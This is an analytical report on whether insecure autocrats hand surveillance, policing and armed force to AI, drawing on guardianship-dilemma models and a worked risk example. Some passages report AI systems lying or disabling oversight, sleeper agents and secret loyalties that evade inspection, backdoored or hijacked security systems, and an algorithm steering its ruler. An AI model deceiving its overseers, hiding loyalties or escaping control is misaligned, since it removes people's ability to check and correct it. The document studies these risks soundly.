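# Regime insecurity and the delegation of security work to AI in autocracies

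## The question, the kinds of autocracy and the levels of delegation

An autocracy is a state whose rulers took or keep power without fair, competitive elections. Such rulers stay in office partly by force, which has always required people such as informers, police officers, prison guards, soldiers and the officers who command them. Artificial intelligence can now do some of this work, from searching camera footage for a face to steering an armed drone. Regime insecurity, a ruler's risk of losing power, could lead the ruler to hand over either more or less of this work to AI, and there are good arguments for both.

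Insecurity may speed delegation, because the ruler needs a force that will not defect. Human forces can defect, as they did in Romania in December 1989. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force against the population, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, as Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI by small steps, describes two checks that security forces place on a government. They can overthrow a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others do it. They can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or as individual officers. Automation weakens both checks. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from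 Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that even dictators now depend on other people, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one person alone.

Insecurity could instead slow delegation, because a ruler in danger cannot risk a new source of failure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines a robot army and police force that are totally loyal to a dictator, then lists how someone else could take them over, through political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or cyberattack. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, also considers AI that misbehaves without being hijacked. Some language models already lie or disable the mechanisms meant to oversee them, and Weber counts "rogue AI" as a new vulnerability for the Chinese Communist Party. Machine failure here means harm to the ruler from a system that makes mistakes,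 has been tampered with, serves someone else or pursues its own aims. A ruler can jail a disloyal general to deter the next one, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for software.

Under both arguments, people and machines can each fail the ruler. An insecure ruler is more likely to need the force soon, which makes either failure more dangerous, so insecurity alone does not determine whether the ruler delegates more or less to AI. That depends on which failure the ruler thinks is more likely when the force is needed, which may depend on who the enemy is.

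### Who threatens the ruler

Svolik argues that two conflicts shape politics in dictatorships. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between the rulers and the majority they exclude from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and the allies he needs to govern, such as party bosses and generals. These conflicts create two of the sources of insecurity. Mass threat is the danger of revolt from below, such as the one that ended Ceaușescu's rule. Elite threat is the danger from inside the regime, as when Leonid Brezhnev, a member of the Soviet leadership, replaced Nikita Khrushchev as its head in 1964. Svolik's two problems do not cover foreign threat, the danger from another state, though the data include cases of it. Saddam Hussein, for example, had crushed every rival in Iraq but fell to a foreign occupier.

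The data on how authoritarian leaders are removed are lopsided. Svolik collected the cases from 1946 to 2008 in which such a leader lost office by nonconstitutional means, and could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
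| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. On these figures an autocrat should worry about colleagues first. But a count of falls is not a count of dangers. A ruler who spends heavily on crushing crowds, and succeeds, never appears in the uprising row. The categories also run together at the moment that matters most, since the Bucharest crowd became fatal to Ceaușescu only when the army stopped obeying. (Political scientists call the underlying problem the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler.)

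The three threats need separate treatment because the same technology can help against one and hurt against another. A camera network finds protesters but does much less against an interior minister who runs it. Automated weapons may hold off a foreign army, but that army's hackers have the most reason to break into them. Theory has tended to concentrate on popular revolt. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) begins with Svolik's two challenges, revolution from below and palace coups. In its framework, though, surveillance, censorship, repression and public spending all protect the regime in the same way, by making the public less likely to revolt. This leaves out palace coups, through which two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data fell.

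### Who can check the ruler

Autocracies also differ in how far anyone can restrain the leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) provide the standard classification in *New Data Set*, which codes 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They classify each regime by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A regime is a dominant-party dictatorship if a ruling party controls them, military rule if the officer corps does, a monarchy if a royal family does, and personalist if a narrower group around one dictator does. There are also hybrids and a few rarer types. They briefly define a personalist regime as an autocracy in which one man, "military or civilian", has discretion over policy and personnel.

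A regime led by a general is military if other generals can restrain him and personalist if he has escaped their control. To tell the two apart, the coders asked factual questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. An institutionalized regime is the opposite of a personalist one, because a party, an army or some other lasting body limits the leader. The party-based regime is the main example.

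The distinction matters for insecurity because losing office is more dangerous for personalist leaders. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted personalist leaders went into exile, went to prison or died, against 37% in dominant-party regimes. Personalist leaders and their regimes also tend to fall together, whereas a party regime often survives its leader's removal. A threat to the ruler is therefore nearly the same as a threat to the regime under personalist rule, but the two can be quite different in a party-based regime. A party might welcome a surveillance system that its general secretary has reason to fear, or the other way round.

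Fixed labels don't capture how regimes change over time. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright used dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions, each of which can change from year to year. A country can therefore score high on party dominance and still become more personalist. Something like this happened in Cambodia, where Hun Sen took three decades to turn a regime in which the ruling party had real influence into one-man rule.

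China matters most here because so much of the evidence on AI comes from there. In 2018, when the country removed presidential term limits, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright applied an eight-part index of personalism to Xi Jinping in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?* They found that Xi largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus, and that high office depended on personal loyalty. But he had risen through an established party and had no private security force like Vladimir Putin's National Guard in Russia. They concluded that Xi had not crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship but was moving closer. Wen, in *The Personalist Republic of China*, goes further, arguing that loyalty to Xi now outweighs retirement ages, job rotation and collective decision-making. Whichever view is right, a study that classifies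 China as "party-based" for the whole period since 2012 will attribute to the party choices that may increasingly be Xi's.

### How much the machine may do

The use of AI in security work ranges from search tools to armed robots. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch 2026), a survey of public attitudes to military AI, sorts systems into three levels by how far authority to decide shifts from people to machines: decision support, a human in the loop, and full autonomy. For police work, it helps to separate decision support that names a suspect from decision support that proposes an arrest, which gives four levels of delegation.

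1. Identify. A camera system names a face, and officers decide what to do about it. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after a one-person protest, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.
2. Recommend. The system proposes an arrest and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. A system in Shanghai can reportedly advise judges and prosecutors on whether to arrest a suspect or grant a suspended sentence. The example comes from KION, a Californian news station, in its account of a study of Chinese AI by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), *The party's AI*.
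3. Act after human approval. An officer confirms that a suspect may not leave the city, and the system then cancels the train ticket and stops the car from starting. The nearest real case that Weber describes is a city-management system that Lenovo launched in March 2025, with Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. It can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, while people set the goals and approve the crucial steps.
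4. Act alone. The system applies a rule and coercion follows, with no officer deciding the individual case. China's pandemic health codes came close. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of colour could stop that person from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home.

The level of delegation does not measure how much harm a machine can do, so Jungherr and colleagues treat lethality as a separate dimension. A system that blocks train tickets on its own can do far less harm than one that shoots on its own. Weber's account of China suggests that machines there act mainly by denying services, and that physical force still needs people. Official language can mislead about the level of delegation. Planning documents from one Shanghai district describe cameras and drones that will "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law", which sounds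 like acting alone, but one of the uses KION mentions is alerting police to a gathering crowd, which is identification.

The scale is weakest at the boundary between approval and autonomy. Jungherr and colleagues write that human control is meaningful only if the person understands what the system is doing, follows it in real time, can step in, and answers for the result. The number of alerts alone can make this impossible. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in ten thousand is a genuine threat to the regime. In a city of ten million, a system with that accuracy for both the dangerous and the harmless would flag 990 of the 1,000 real threats and about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one alert in a hundred would be correct. Officers who check every alert lose the speed that made the system attractive, but if they approve alerts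 without looking, the system is effectively acting alone.

An official can also approve a goal instead of a specific act. Weber imagines an officer who tells a city's AI to make sure a protest does not happen again. The system then identifies the protesters, bars them from public transport for two days and messages their friends. Although a human gave the order, the system chose every target and penalty, so in substance it was much closer to acting alone than to acting after approval.

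### Buying a system and giving it authority

Adoption means buying or installing an AI system, regardless of how much it is allowed to decide. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. Researchers can measure adoption by counting contracts, invoices and cameras, but delegation is harder to measure because autocracies seldom publish the operating rules and software settings that determine it.

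China shows that a state can adopt security technology widely while delegating little authority to it. Weber puts the number of surveillance cameras at 700 million, one for every two citizens. In March 2025 a police bureau in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid patrol robot, part of a network that includes drones, walking robots and driverless cars. Yet the police have a maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and in Weber's account robots may only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, not arrest them.

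A ruler can have good reasons to adopt more AI without delegating more authority to it. Information from machines is valuable even if the machines have no authority, partly because it helps the ruler check the regime's own staff. Weber describes leaders in Beijing who want to watch events directly, so that local officials can no longer play down a riot or exaggerate a success. The party also keeps several rival security agencies so that none of them becomes indispensable. A camera feed adds another source of information to that arrangement, whereas a single system with the power to command could undo it. A human enforcer who ignores a false alert also does the ruler little harm.

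Beijing experienced the alternative with the health codes, which gave provincial officials the power to confine people by app. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest over a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them.

We therefore cannot tell from purchases alone which of the two hypotheses is right. Frightened rulers will buy cameras whether they trust machines more than soldiers or would never let a machine make an arrest. Delegation can also rise without a purchase, if a ministry changes a rule or a vendor updates the software on robots the police already own. The difference between the hypotheses would show in enforcement, where rulers still depend on people who can "shirk, defect, or disobey", in the words of a summary of Lian's October 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy.

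Even a clear freeze is hard to interpret. The Chinese maxim is evidence about delegation, which is rarer and more useful than a camera count, but it does not show a motive. Weber reports that police officers justify it by saying that people have emotional intelligence and can manage complex crises. Weber's own concern is that a machine could be hijacked or disobey, and Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents in time. A patrol robot of 2025 may also simply have been unable to arrest anybody, in which case a ruler would lose nothing by forbidding arrests, whether or not the ruler feared the robot.

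## Models of rulers and the forces that guard them

Camera counts and police maxims don't establish a ruler's motives, so it helps to work out what a calculating ruler would want from a guard. Political scientists have done this for human guards. Their models have a few players, each with a few choices, who pursue their own interests and foresee what the others will do. In these models, the ruler delegates force or judgement, always to another person.

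Models of rulers and their guards start from the guardianship dilemma, which is that the force that protects a ruler can also remove that ruler. Machiavelli saw the problem in mercenary captains, who would either use their skill for their own ends or lack skill and lose the ruler's wars. A few states, such as Costa Rica, avoid the dilemma by having no army. Most rulers keep one and try to make it harmless by setting up rival forces, limiting budgets or promoting officers from their own ethnic group. On the traditional view, these measures only ease the dilemma, because a worse outside threat requires a stronger army, which increases the danger of a coup. If so, an insecure ruler would have good reason to want guards with no ambitions of their own.

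### Generals who inherit the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, which the traditional view leaves out. After soldiers in Mali overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, they still faced a Tuareg rebellion.

Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler moves first and chooses the general's social group, his competence and the resources he will command. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, whoever holds power must fight a threat, which can be a foreign army or a revolt at home. A general who seizes power and survives gets 1. A general who serves a ruler who survives gets b, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for members of privileged groups. A general who loses, whether to the ruler or to the threat, gets nothing. Attempting a coup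 reduces his payoff by k.

Let W be the chance that a coup succeeds and D the chance that the army defeats the threat. Loyalty is then worth bD to the general, and a coup is worth WD − k. He stays loyal when

D(W − b) ≤ k

A more dangerous enemy lowers D. The reward for a coup shrinks while its cost stays the same, so a serious enough threat deters even an ambitious general from attempting one.

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and k at 0.3. An army of strength S beats an opponent of strength T with probability S/(S + T), and the ruler's own defences against a coup have strength 1. Against an outside threat of strength 1, the army that gives the ruler the best value for money has strength 3. W and D are then both 0.75, so the left side of the condition is 0.375 and the general rebels. To keep him loyal, the ruler has to cut the army's strength to about 2.2, which lowers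 its chance of beating the threat from 75% to 69%. Against a threat of strength 4, the best army has strength 4. W is then 0.8 and D is 0.5, so the left side is 0.275 and the general stays loyal, even though this army is stronger than the one he would use to rebel in the first case. The ruler is still worse off, since the army loses to the threat half the time.

If the ruler and the general both know how large the threat is, nobody in the model attempts a coup. The ruler hires the ablest general available and trims his resources whenever a full-strength army would tempt him to rebel. Coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler builds an army of strength 4 for a threat that turns out to have strength 1. The general, who knew this, now has an 80% chance of winning a coup and little to fear afterwards, so he rebels. If the ruler instead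 underestimates a threat of strength 4 and keeps the army at 2.2, the army stays loyal but has only a 35% chance of defeating the threat. McMahon and Slantchev think armies usually do know more, because assessing threats is their job. In *Appendix C* to the article, they add that soldiers have a reason to keep that knowledge to themselves, because soldiers and politicians often want different things.

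The evidence for the model is suggestive. The model implies that coups should be most common in long periods of peace, when nobody can check a general's estimate of the danger, and rarest in war. Piplani and Talmadge did find fewer coups in wartime, and Arbatli and Arbatli found fewer during international crises, though both pairs explain the pattern differently from the model. McMahon and Slantchev also followed 27 senior Iraqi commanders from the last two years of the Iran-Iraq War. After the war ended in 1988, 19 of them kept their posts or won promotion, which suggests that Saddam Hussein did not tolerate able officers only while he needed them. Even if the four who left no trace in the records were purged, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive. Mali fits the model less well, because its soldiers took power while the rebellion was in plain view, when the model predicts that an army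 will be loyal.

In the model, human troops are least likely to stage a coup during a war that everybody can see. This weakens the case for choosing machines over soldiers in the situation where it looked strongest. The model also points to a use for AI that involves very little delegation. If coups come from the gap between what the general knows and what the ruler knows, drones and cameras that report straight to the palace should narrow it. The ruler could then fund the army correctly and leave people in command of it.

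### Soldiers who stand aside

An army in that model can only obey or seize power. The Romanian army did neither in 1989 when it stopped using force against the crowds. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds this third option, defection, in which the army lets an uprising or rebellion succeed and hopes to survive under the next government.

In the model, a ruler and a military face a movement from outside the regime. The ruler chooses between a competent military and a personalist one, which fights less well. The military values the ruler's survival more in some circumstances than in others, and the ruler cannot know in advance how much it will value it. The military then chooses whether to stay loyal, stage a coup or defect.

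The *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* gives the payoffs. A competent military has some prospects under a new regime, and it keeps all of them if it stands aside but only a fraction if it fights for the ruler and loses. A personalist military never gains by standing aside, so the only threat it poses to the ruler is a coup.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new regime would be worth 0.5 to a competent army that stands aside and 0.25 to one that fights and loses. If the army has an 80% chance of beating the rebels, it will fight for any ruler whose survival is worth at least 0.56 to it. If its chance drops to 50%, the ruler's survival must be worth at least 0.75. A stronger revolt therefore makes the army more likely to stand aside, but it also makes a coup less attractive, as in the older model.

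The extent of this depends on who is rebelling. If the rebels would destroy the officer corps, the army gains nothing by standing aside, so it fights. Paine concludes that a competent military will be loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite. Moderates would keep the army largely as it is, so a competent army may not fight them. A ruler facing moderates may therefore prefer the personalist force, however strong the threat, because it will fight despite being weaker.

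A country with no recorded coups may still have an unreliable army. In Paine's model, as the army's prospects under a new regime improve, the chance of a coup can drop to zero because the army would rather defect, even as the ruler's chance of survival keeps falling. A ruler who faces little risk of a coup may therefore still want machines such as drones, which have no careers to protect under the next government, although the people who operate them do.

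### Loyalty, competence and the price of repression

Rulers also delegate judgements, such as how much danger they are in. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who relies on a lieutenant for this. When the regime is vulnerable, the dictator can survive by choosing a safe but costly policy, and falls if he chooses a risky one. The lieutenant receives information about the danger, which is more accurate the more competent he is, and also learns what the opposition would pay him for betrayal. He can then tell the truth or assure a vulnerable dictator that the regime is safe.

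In Egorov and Sonin's model, competent lieutenants are cheaper to bribe. Suppose the dictator is vulnerable half the time, and the lieutenant earns a wage of 1 if he is honest and suffers a punishment of 1 if he lies and the dictator survives. A lieutenant whose information is right 60% of the time will betray the dictator only for a bribe above 2.33, because he may have misjudged the danger and be punished when the dictator survives. For one who is right 90% of the time, any bribe above 1.22 is enough. A dictator who picks a less competent lieutenant therefore gets less accurate advice, but the lieutenant is more likely to report what he believes.

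How much competence a dictator gives up for loyalty depends on how much worse losing power would be than keeping it. Egorov and Sonin argue that repression widens this gap. In their model, repression means executing the loser of a power struggle. An execution removes a rival and makes an early challenge less likely, but it also gives the dictator a reputation for killing opponents. Whoever wins the next struggle will not dare to spare such a dictator, who might return to power. A dictator who has spared rivals can hope to be spared too and even to regain power, as 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century did. Once losing power means death, the dictator appoints more loyal and less competent people, makes worse decisions and becomes more likely to fall. Vladimir Putin, the article's main example, has put as many as seven former bodyguards into high office.

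A regime's institutions can lower these stakes. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note in *Authoritarian Institutions* that an autocrat's successor often controls the former ruler's fate. A ruling party that regularly rotates its leaders makes both loyalty and succession less of a problem. This fits Geddes and colleagues' finding that losing office is more dangerous for personalist leaders.

This seems to conflict with McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which the ruler always hires the best general and controls him through the budget, but competence means different things in the two models. For McMahon and Slantchev it is skill at fighting, and they object to an earlier version of the theory because a ruler with a dangerous enemy can hardly risk an incompetent defender. In the other model it is knowledge of the ruler's weak points. The same dictator might well want able tank commanders and a dim intelligence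 chief. The lieutenant in the other model also cannot take power himself, only help somebody else do so. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the lieutenant can try to take power himself.

Egorov and Sonin find that when leaders repress, more effective repression leads them to appoint less competent lieutenants. If AI surveillance makes repression more effective, the ruler's human advisers should become less competent. That would make AI advice more attractive and leave fewer people able to notice when it was wrong.

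### Adding machines to the choice

The example that follows puts machines into the comparison. It is this report's own illustration, with made-up numbers. It compares a force of people with a force of machines that act alone, the highest level of delegation, and uses five quantities:

- t is the chance of a revolt.
- r is the chance that human guards stop a revolt.
- r' is the chance that machines stop a revolt.
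- c is the chance of a coup by the guards.
- m is the chance of machine failure that costs the ruler power.

With human guards, the ruler falls if they fail to stop a revolt or if they stage a coup, so the risk is t(1 − r) + c. With machines the risk is t(1 − r') + m. (Adding the chances assumes that the two disasters never happen together, which makes little difference when they are small.) Machines are safer when

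t(r' − r) + c > m

Suppose human guards stop 60% of revolts and machines stop 80%, the chance of a coup by the guards is 5%, and the chance of machine failure is 12%. The ruler should then switch to machines once the chance of a revolt passes 35%. Below that, the machines' extra reliability against revolts does not make up for replacing a 5% risk of a coup with a 12% risk of machine failure. If the guards are less loyal and the chance of a coup is 15%, machines are safer whatever the chance of a revolt.

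These cases hold machine failure constant, which may unduly favor machines. A frightened ruler might install them in a hurry, and enemies have more reason to sabotage them when the regime is in trouble. If m instead rises with the threat, so that m = 0.12 + 0.25t, and c returns to 5%, machines are never the safer choice, and their disadvantage grows as a revolt becomes more likely.

| Assumptions | Risk at t = 0.1, people / machines | Risk at t = 0.5, people / machines |
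|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05, m = 0.12 | 9% / 14% | 25% / 22% |
| c = 0.15, m = 0.12 | 19% / 14% | 35% / 22% |
| c = 0.05, m = 0.12 + 0.25t | 9% / 16.5% | 25% / 34.5% |

Fear of revolt pushes the ruler towards machines in the first row and away from them in the last. Each extra percentage point of revolt risk adds 0.2 points to the machines' advantage over people, because machines stop 80% of revolts and people stop 60%. In the last row, each extra point also raises the risk of machine failure by 0.25 points, which outweighs the added advantage.

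The human side of the comparison may also change with the threat, since McMahon and Slantchev's argument suggests that c should fall as the threat gets worse. Suppose c starts at 15% and falls by 0.2 points for each point of revolt risk, while m stays at 12%. Machines are then safer by three percentage points whether t is 0.1 or 0.5, so the threat of revolt does not affect the choice.

Paine's argument works in the other direction. If the army expects to do well under the rebels, r could be far below 0.6 when a serious revolt comes. At t = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the risk with people is 35%, just above the 34.5% for machines even when haste and sabotage make them less reliable. If the rebels threaten to hang the officers, r might be 0.9 instead, which brings the risk with people down to 10%, and the ruler should keep the army. (Both models are about how strong a threat is, while t is how likely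 one is. The two often rise together, but a ruler can face a small revolt that is almost certain.)

Elite threat enters the formula through c, and a higher c always favours machines. This makes fear of one's own officers a simpler motive for delegation than fear of popular unrest. But delegation only works if the conspirators cannot take control of the machines. If an interior minister has the passwords, the risk he poses moves from c to m, and the ruler gains nothing. A foreign enemy can raise both t, by threatening invasion, and m, by breaking into the software.

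If losing power is equally bad whichever guard fails, making that loss twice as bad doubles both sides of the comparison, and the ruler still switches at 35%. Higher stakes matter when the safer option is also expensive or unpleasant. A ruler who expects to be shot after losing power will accept more expense or unpleasantness for a small gain in safety than one who expects a comfortable exile, but both will consider the same option safer.

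### A ruler in a hurry

The example has a single period, so it treats a failure next week the same as a failure in ten years, but a ruler who may not survive the month will care more about the first. Suppose that only 4 points of the 12% chance of machine failure fall within the crisis, and the other 8 come later, when hidden flaws surface or someone buys access to a supplier's backdoor. A ruler who ignores everything after the crisis compares a 4% chance of machine failure with a 5% chance of a coup, and prefers machines at every level of threat. Egorov and Sonin find a similar effect for repression, which brings some quiet now but danger later, and so is more attractive to a leader who values the future less.

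Impatience can also lead a ruler to keep human guards, because a new system has to be installed and tested, and operators have to learn to use it. If machines stop only 50% of revolts in their first months, then at t = 0.5 they carry a risk of 29%, even without counting later failures, against 25% for the existing guards. A desperate ruler would do best to give more authority to machines that are already installed and working, which someone must have bought in calmer times. Insecurity might then appear in the record as purchases before the trouble and a change in the rules during it, and a researcher who counted only contracts signed in the crisis would miss both.

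### What the answer depends on

In this example, whether insecurity speeds or slows delegation depends mainly on how fast machine failure rises with the threat, compared with how badly human guards fail the ruler under the same threat. Nobody has measured how fast machine failure rises, and the two main models of human guards disagree unless one knows what the rebels would do to the army. A high initial m delays the switch to machines but does not change whether a growing threat pushes the ruler toward them or away from them.

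The example also favors the machine force by assuming that it carries no coup risk apart from machine failure. People still have to maintain the machines and give them targets. If those people have even a 3% chance of turning the force on the ruler, the switching point in the first case rises from a 35% chance of revolt to 50%.

A ruler can also combine people and machines. Systems that only identify suspects may lower c by watching the officers, while adding little to m.

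## Arguments about replacing human guards with machines

Officers still control the weapons even when machines monitor them. Some writers expect frightened rulers to replace human guards with machines too. Others think this would exchange a danger the ruler understands for one he does not. Most of these arguments concern technology that no autocrat yet owns, so they are about what a ruler could gain or lose by delegating security work, and they offer little evidence of how much any ruler has delegated.

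### Guards without wages or opinions

Roff (2016), in an essay for the politics blog Duck of Minerva, starts from a theory by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing keeps them in office. A ruler who governs by violence has to keep its enforcers satisfied. Autonomous weapons could do their work without demanding higher pay or objecting to a policy, especially if the weapons used face recognition and records of people's movements and posts. The ruler could then frighten the rest of the coalition into support instead of paying for it. Roff also assumes that these weapons will spread, through open sale or the black market, to states that cannot build them.

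A ruler who replaces guards with machines still has to pay people to repair the machines and update their software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. The total bill may therefore shrink, but the money would go to fewer people, each with more leverage. A ruler can easily replace a conscript who wants more money, but perhaps not the only engineer who understands the targeting system. In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, supporters stay loyal partly because the leader could replace them, so it is dangerous for a ruler to depend on a few irreplaceable engineers.

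Roff anticipates the objection that rulers will always need institutions, and that the people in them will always want something. Roff replies that past systems of terror were precarious because they relied on people, who are "corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", and that nobody has yet seen a system that did not rely on them. Roff accepts that the outcome will vary with the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources or foreign aid.

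A reader's comment under the essay describes a nearer-term version, in which remote operators control riot-control robots. There would be fewer operators than the riot police they replaced, and they would work unarmed in a handful of buildings, where digital records would track what each of them did and a few armed loyalists could manage them all. Because the machines would decide almost nothing, a ruler could get much of what Roff describes by adopting them while delegating very little. However, a conspirator would need to capture only those few buildings.

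Human guards may also refuse to go as far as the ruler wants. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that autocracies today must act through people, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Amodei expects AI-enabled autocracies to have no such limits. Whether the AI has limits depends on who builds it. Forethought wants developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and a foreign system might also refuse other orders from a ruler who bought it.

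Horowitz asked which governments and groups would want AI weapons in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review, Horowitz argued that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place" and so are attracted to handing some military decisions to algorithms. Horowitz wrote that democracies also have a motive, since machines can spare their soldiers, and that rich countries with small populations could use machines to make up for a lack of recruits. An autocracy may therefore build autonomous weapons because it fears its soldiers or because it has too few of them.

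Horowitz also describes how armed forces resist machines that threaten their most prestigious jobs. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, was slow to invest in drones. Unlike American pilots, who can only lobby, an autocrat's guards can remove him from power. If they expect robots to replace them, they have a reason to act while they still have the weapons. Announcing this plan is most dangerous for a ruler whose guards are already restless, so he might postpone replacing them even if he would much prefer robots.

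### Building in loyalty and checking it

Forethought argues that AI will become able to do the work of soldiers and officials, that its developers will be able to make it obey one person, and that a leader will be able to get that version deployed. The first claim depends on AI becoming far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when the report came out. Insecurity matters to the third claim. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. A military that believes it is fighting for survival may see badly vetted systems as the lesser evil.

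Roff describes a ruler who delegates security work to machines because he fears his guards, while Forethought describes a leader who can delegate it because everyone is in a hurry and nobody is checking. The second mechanism should matter less in an autocracy, where few people could have stopped the leader anyway. Haste also makes the ruler more likely to end up with machines that serve someone else.

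The second step has two premises, that someone can build loyalty into a robot and that the ruler can check it. A bodyguard is loyal to a man he knows, but a robot can only accept commands that carry the right voice, password or cryptographic key, so a thief who steals the key can command the robot. The designers also have to decide in advance what the robot should do if the ruler is unconscious or is giving orders at gunpoint. Forethought makes a similar point about ambiguous cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which different authorities disagree about what is legal.

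Checking a machine's loyalty is harder, because it may appear to serve its owner while working for somebody else, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception easy to detect and thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. It expects detection to become harder and insertion easier as AI improves and does more of the work of building its successors. An inspector with weaker AI than the supplier might then miss a secret loyalty.

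A ruler is less able to check a machine's code than a government that can consult several independent laboratories. He cannot read the code himself, so he has to trust the inspectors, who may work for the supplier, a foreign state or the interior minister. He can therefore rely on the machine only as far as he can rely on the person who certified it.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat could adopt the first recommendation as a modern version of the rival security forces that rulers have long kept. He would presumably reject the second because he wants to command all the military AI himself.

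Buying from several suppliers protects a ruler only if their systems fail independently. Suppose a hundred garrisons protect a regime, and the ruler falls if more than half desert. If each has a 10% chance of deserting and decides independently, the ruler will practically never fall. Now suppose that machines run all the garrisons on the same software, with a 5% chance of a flaw that lets an enemy take every one of them. Each garrison is half as likely to fail, but the ruler now has a 5% chance of falling. Real soldiers do not decide independently, as Ceaușescu's fall showed, but with identical software a single flaw can affect every garrison at once. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a cyberattack can disable an army and may also give the attacker control of its weapons.

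### Guards that fear nothing

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested in a 2018 essay that AI could help autocrats by turning the concentration of all information in one place, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into their great advantage. Farrell (2023) criticises the essay in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) also describes dangers for dictators. One is that nobody can terrorize an algorithm. If a Russian chatbot mocks Vladimir Putin, the security service cannot imprison it, torture it or threaten its family.

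Veitch (2025), a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Criminal law works by threatening people, and authoritarian states are especially practised at this. But no court can meaningfully try or jail an AI agent, which may also be able to copy itself or move elsewhere. Strong states have also benefited from loyalty to the nation or the party, honour and sacrifice, which Veitch argues a machine can only simulate. Veitch adds that AI crosses borders easily and will leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected workers.

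The argument about punishment is weaker than it seems. Rulers threaten guards because they cannot directly change what guards want, but the owner of a machine can retrain it, delete it or switch it off. Simulated loyalty would also be good enough if the machine behaved loyally whenever it mattered. The main difficulty is predicting what the system will do and stopping it in time, which brings back the problem of checking it. Being unable to threaten the system matters most if it can get out of the ruler's reach, because he then cannot switch it off either.

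A ruler can also still frighten the people who make the machines, which gives an autocracy a familiar way to handle at least the problem of rude chatbots. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that Chinese companies complied when the government required their models to censor, and that the models then stopped answering questions about banned topics. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the state sets the political limits and private firms turn them into rules for their products. The resulting censorship is crude. When Pan asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, the whole conversation vanished once Mao Zedong came up.

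Threatening engineers works well against sabotage and carelessness, but it does nothing about faults that no engineer understands, and it gives an engineer who discovers such a fault a strong reason to keep quiet.

In *Nexus*, Harari also warns that a ruler could become the puppet of his own system. He gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard. Harari then imagines a security algorithm that wakes a leader at four in the morning with a warning that the defence minister is about to murder him and a request for permission to kill the minister first. If the leader refuses, he will die if the warning is true, but if he agrees, he may have let the algorithm decide who governs.

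Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not remove the danger, since the machine in this story acts only after human approval. A system that only identifies suspects adds little risk only if the ruler can check its reports another way. Rulers dealt with men like Sejanus by keeping several spy services that informed on one another, and using several AI systems alongside human informants might serve the same purpose. A ruler is most exposed to a mistaken or manipulated system after purging everyone willing to contradict it.

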